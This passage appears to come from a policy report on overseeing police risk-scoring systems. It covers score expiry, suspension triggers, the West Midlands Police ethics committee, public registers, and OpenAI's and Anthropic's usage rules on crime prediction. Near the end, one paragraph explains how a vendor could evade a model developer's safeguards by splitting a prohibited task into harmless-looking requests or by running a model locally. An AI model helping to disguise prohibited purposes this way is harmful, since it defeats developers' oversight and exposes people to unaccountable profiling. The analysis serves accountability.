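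An expiry date prevents officers from acting on outdated scores, as they could in Chicago. No general research finding establishes how long a score should remain valid. For bicycle sellers, a force could start with 30 days and then check how quickly flags lose precision as they age. Once a score expires, the software should hide it until someone recalculates it from current data.

The force should also decide in advance which results will make it suspend the system, because managers who have paid for it may otherwise find reasons to wait. A force that expects a precision of 17% could commit to suspending the system if fewer than 30 of the latest 300 resolved flags prove correct. If precision were still 17%, a count that low would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand batches of that size. Other triggers could include a false positive rate twice as high in one group as in another,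 or a unit that misses too many planted cases.

Precision needs its own trigger because it can fall while other measures barely change. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes a West Midlands Police model that predicts which offenders will move on to high-harm crime. An internal evaluation in 2022 found that the model's accuracy and recall had barely changed since the first tests, but its precision had fallen to 38%. About six in ten of the people it classed as future high-harm offenders were therefore false positives, even though its accuracy was still 92%. A lower base rate could explain the fall in precision, since few people had moved on to high-harm crime in part of that period.

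Individual analysts should also be able to stop the system if they notice something like the false zeros in Allegheny County. The EDPS calls this "stop-the-line" authority and says nobody should suffer reprisals for using it. Before restarting the system, the force should find the cause of the problem and repeat the local test.

### Inspection from outside

A force that checks only itself can overlook a problem or decide not to publish it. An outside ethics committee that includes academics and lay members has advised the West Midlands force since 2019. The committee questions the force's data scientists and publishes most of its papers. It has no powers or budget of its own. The chief constable and the elected police and crime commissioner make the decisions.

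Oswald and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and examined the committee's minutes. Marion Oswald chairs the committee, so the study is not an independent evaluation, but several police interviewees said that the committee's advice had changed projects. For example, the police removed stop-and-search records from the offender model if the search had found nothing. One police interviewee said that removing contested data had not made the model less accurate.

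The committee also objected to a national model for predicting who would commit an offence with a gun or knife, which supposedly made correct predictions 54% of the time. The police shelved it, partly because of those objections. The code turned out to contain an error, and the true figure was much lower. The committee had judged the model by the wrong figure, so an inspector with the power to run the code would have been an additional safeguard.

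The committee was less effective once a system was in use. Its minutes contain no comment on the offender model's loss of precision. There was no set procedure for returning live projects to the committee, and no public document systematically recorded whether the police had followed its advice. One police interviewee complained instead that finished tools sat unused while staff waited for permission the committee had no authority to give.

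The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. It now considers large language models as well as predictive tools, according to the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*.

The EDPS guidance covers daily use in more detail, but there is less evidence of its effect. Its checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, and the EDPS acknowledges that organizations still need standard measures of how well oversight works. The West Midlands study suggests that outsiders can change a system's design, but neither example shows that officers caught more wrong flags as a result.

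An effective inspector would need access to the code, the logs and the planted-case results, as well as the power to suspend the system. The EDPS also describes a proposal to limit inspectors' terms or rotate them, so they do not grow too close to the organization they inspect.

### Notice, correction and public registers

The person scored may know things that no inspector does, such as when he got his phone number. But he can correct a mistake only if he knows about the score. Writing to a million sellers would be impractical, and telling a suspect during an investigation could let him hide evidence.

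The force could notify people individually if it has visited them, shared their score or kept it on file, as soon as telling them would no longer endanger an investigation. The notice should give the main reasons for the score and explain how to challenge it. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the challenge, and any correction should go to everyone who received the score. The force should also count successful challenges, because ten involving reassigned phone numbers would point to a fault in the matching software.

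A police force also needs to describe its scoring system in a public register. The Dutch police already describe their trade fraud tool in a government register. The entry should name the offence, the kinds of data and the vendor, and give the number of flags, the precision, the false positives by group and any suspensions. The force can leave out the exact variables and threshold if publishing them would help thieves avoid detection, but it should include the error rates because they do not reveal how to evade the system.

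### What AI developers allow

If a vendor builds its tool on a general-purpose AI model, the model's developer may forbid uses that the law allows. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November 2026 prohibits assessing or predicting a person's risk of committing a crime solely from personal traits or profiling. This rule closely follows the EU's ban but also applies to OpenAI's customers outside the EU.

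Another, broader clause prohibits evaluating or classifying people based on their social behaviour or personal traits, and does not contain the word "solely". A tool that scored Daniel Reed on his contacts would therefore probably violate it even if the police also had a matching frame number.

Police may use OpenAI's services for law enforcement only with the company's approval, and the company may grant exceptions to "certain restrictions". Its policy does not specify whether an exception could cover crime prediction. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI rules out automated findings that a person meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention. It wants human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and recognizes that reviewers may lack the time to assess a system's output. An analyst with nine minutes per flag would be one such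 reviewer.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to customers who reach its Claude models through cloud providers or resellers, and to people who use products containing Claude. It could therefore bind a police force that has never dealt with Anthropic. In a policy update, Anthropic says it still restricts surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring in law enforcement. An earlier version of the policy explicitly prohibited predictive policing and social scoring.

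Anthropic can also relax its rules for selected government customers. Its *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example but keeps the ban on domestic surveillance. When deciding on an exception, the company considers how much independent and democratic oversight the agency has. The restrictions seem to have some effect, since Gizmodo cites a report that law enforcement agencies have felt stifled by them.

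Developers can enforce such rules by training models to refuse certain requests, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes. Anthropic can also block or change the model's responses and limit or end a customer's access, according to ConductAtlas' *Universal Usage Standards*, a summary of the company's terms. For sensitive government uses, OpenAI mentions audit logs and classifiers that detect misuse.

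These methods work best when the prohibited purpose is visible in the request. A vendor could ask a model only whether a photograph shows a cutting tool, then add the points to Reed's score in its own software. The developer would see only a harmless question about a picture. If the vendor ran a downloadable model on its own computers, the developer would see no requests and would have no access to cut off.

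Outsiders have even less information. The Intercept (2026) reports that the public has no proof of the surveillance limits OpenAI claims for its contract with the Pentagon. The digital rights group EFF criticizes the contract for banning domestic surveillance only "consistent with applicable laws", because the US government interprets those laws loosely. Similar wording in a police contract would hardly restrict a sweep of public posts, which American police can generally read without a warrant.

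The police force can make the model developer's rules easier to enforce. Its contract can require the vendor to name the underlying model, describe the whole scoring process to the model's developer and show the developer's written approval for that use. The force can then publish the approval and its conditions in the register, so that a journalist or defence lawyer who finds the system being used differently can report it to the developer.
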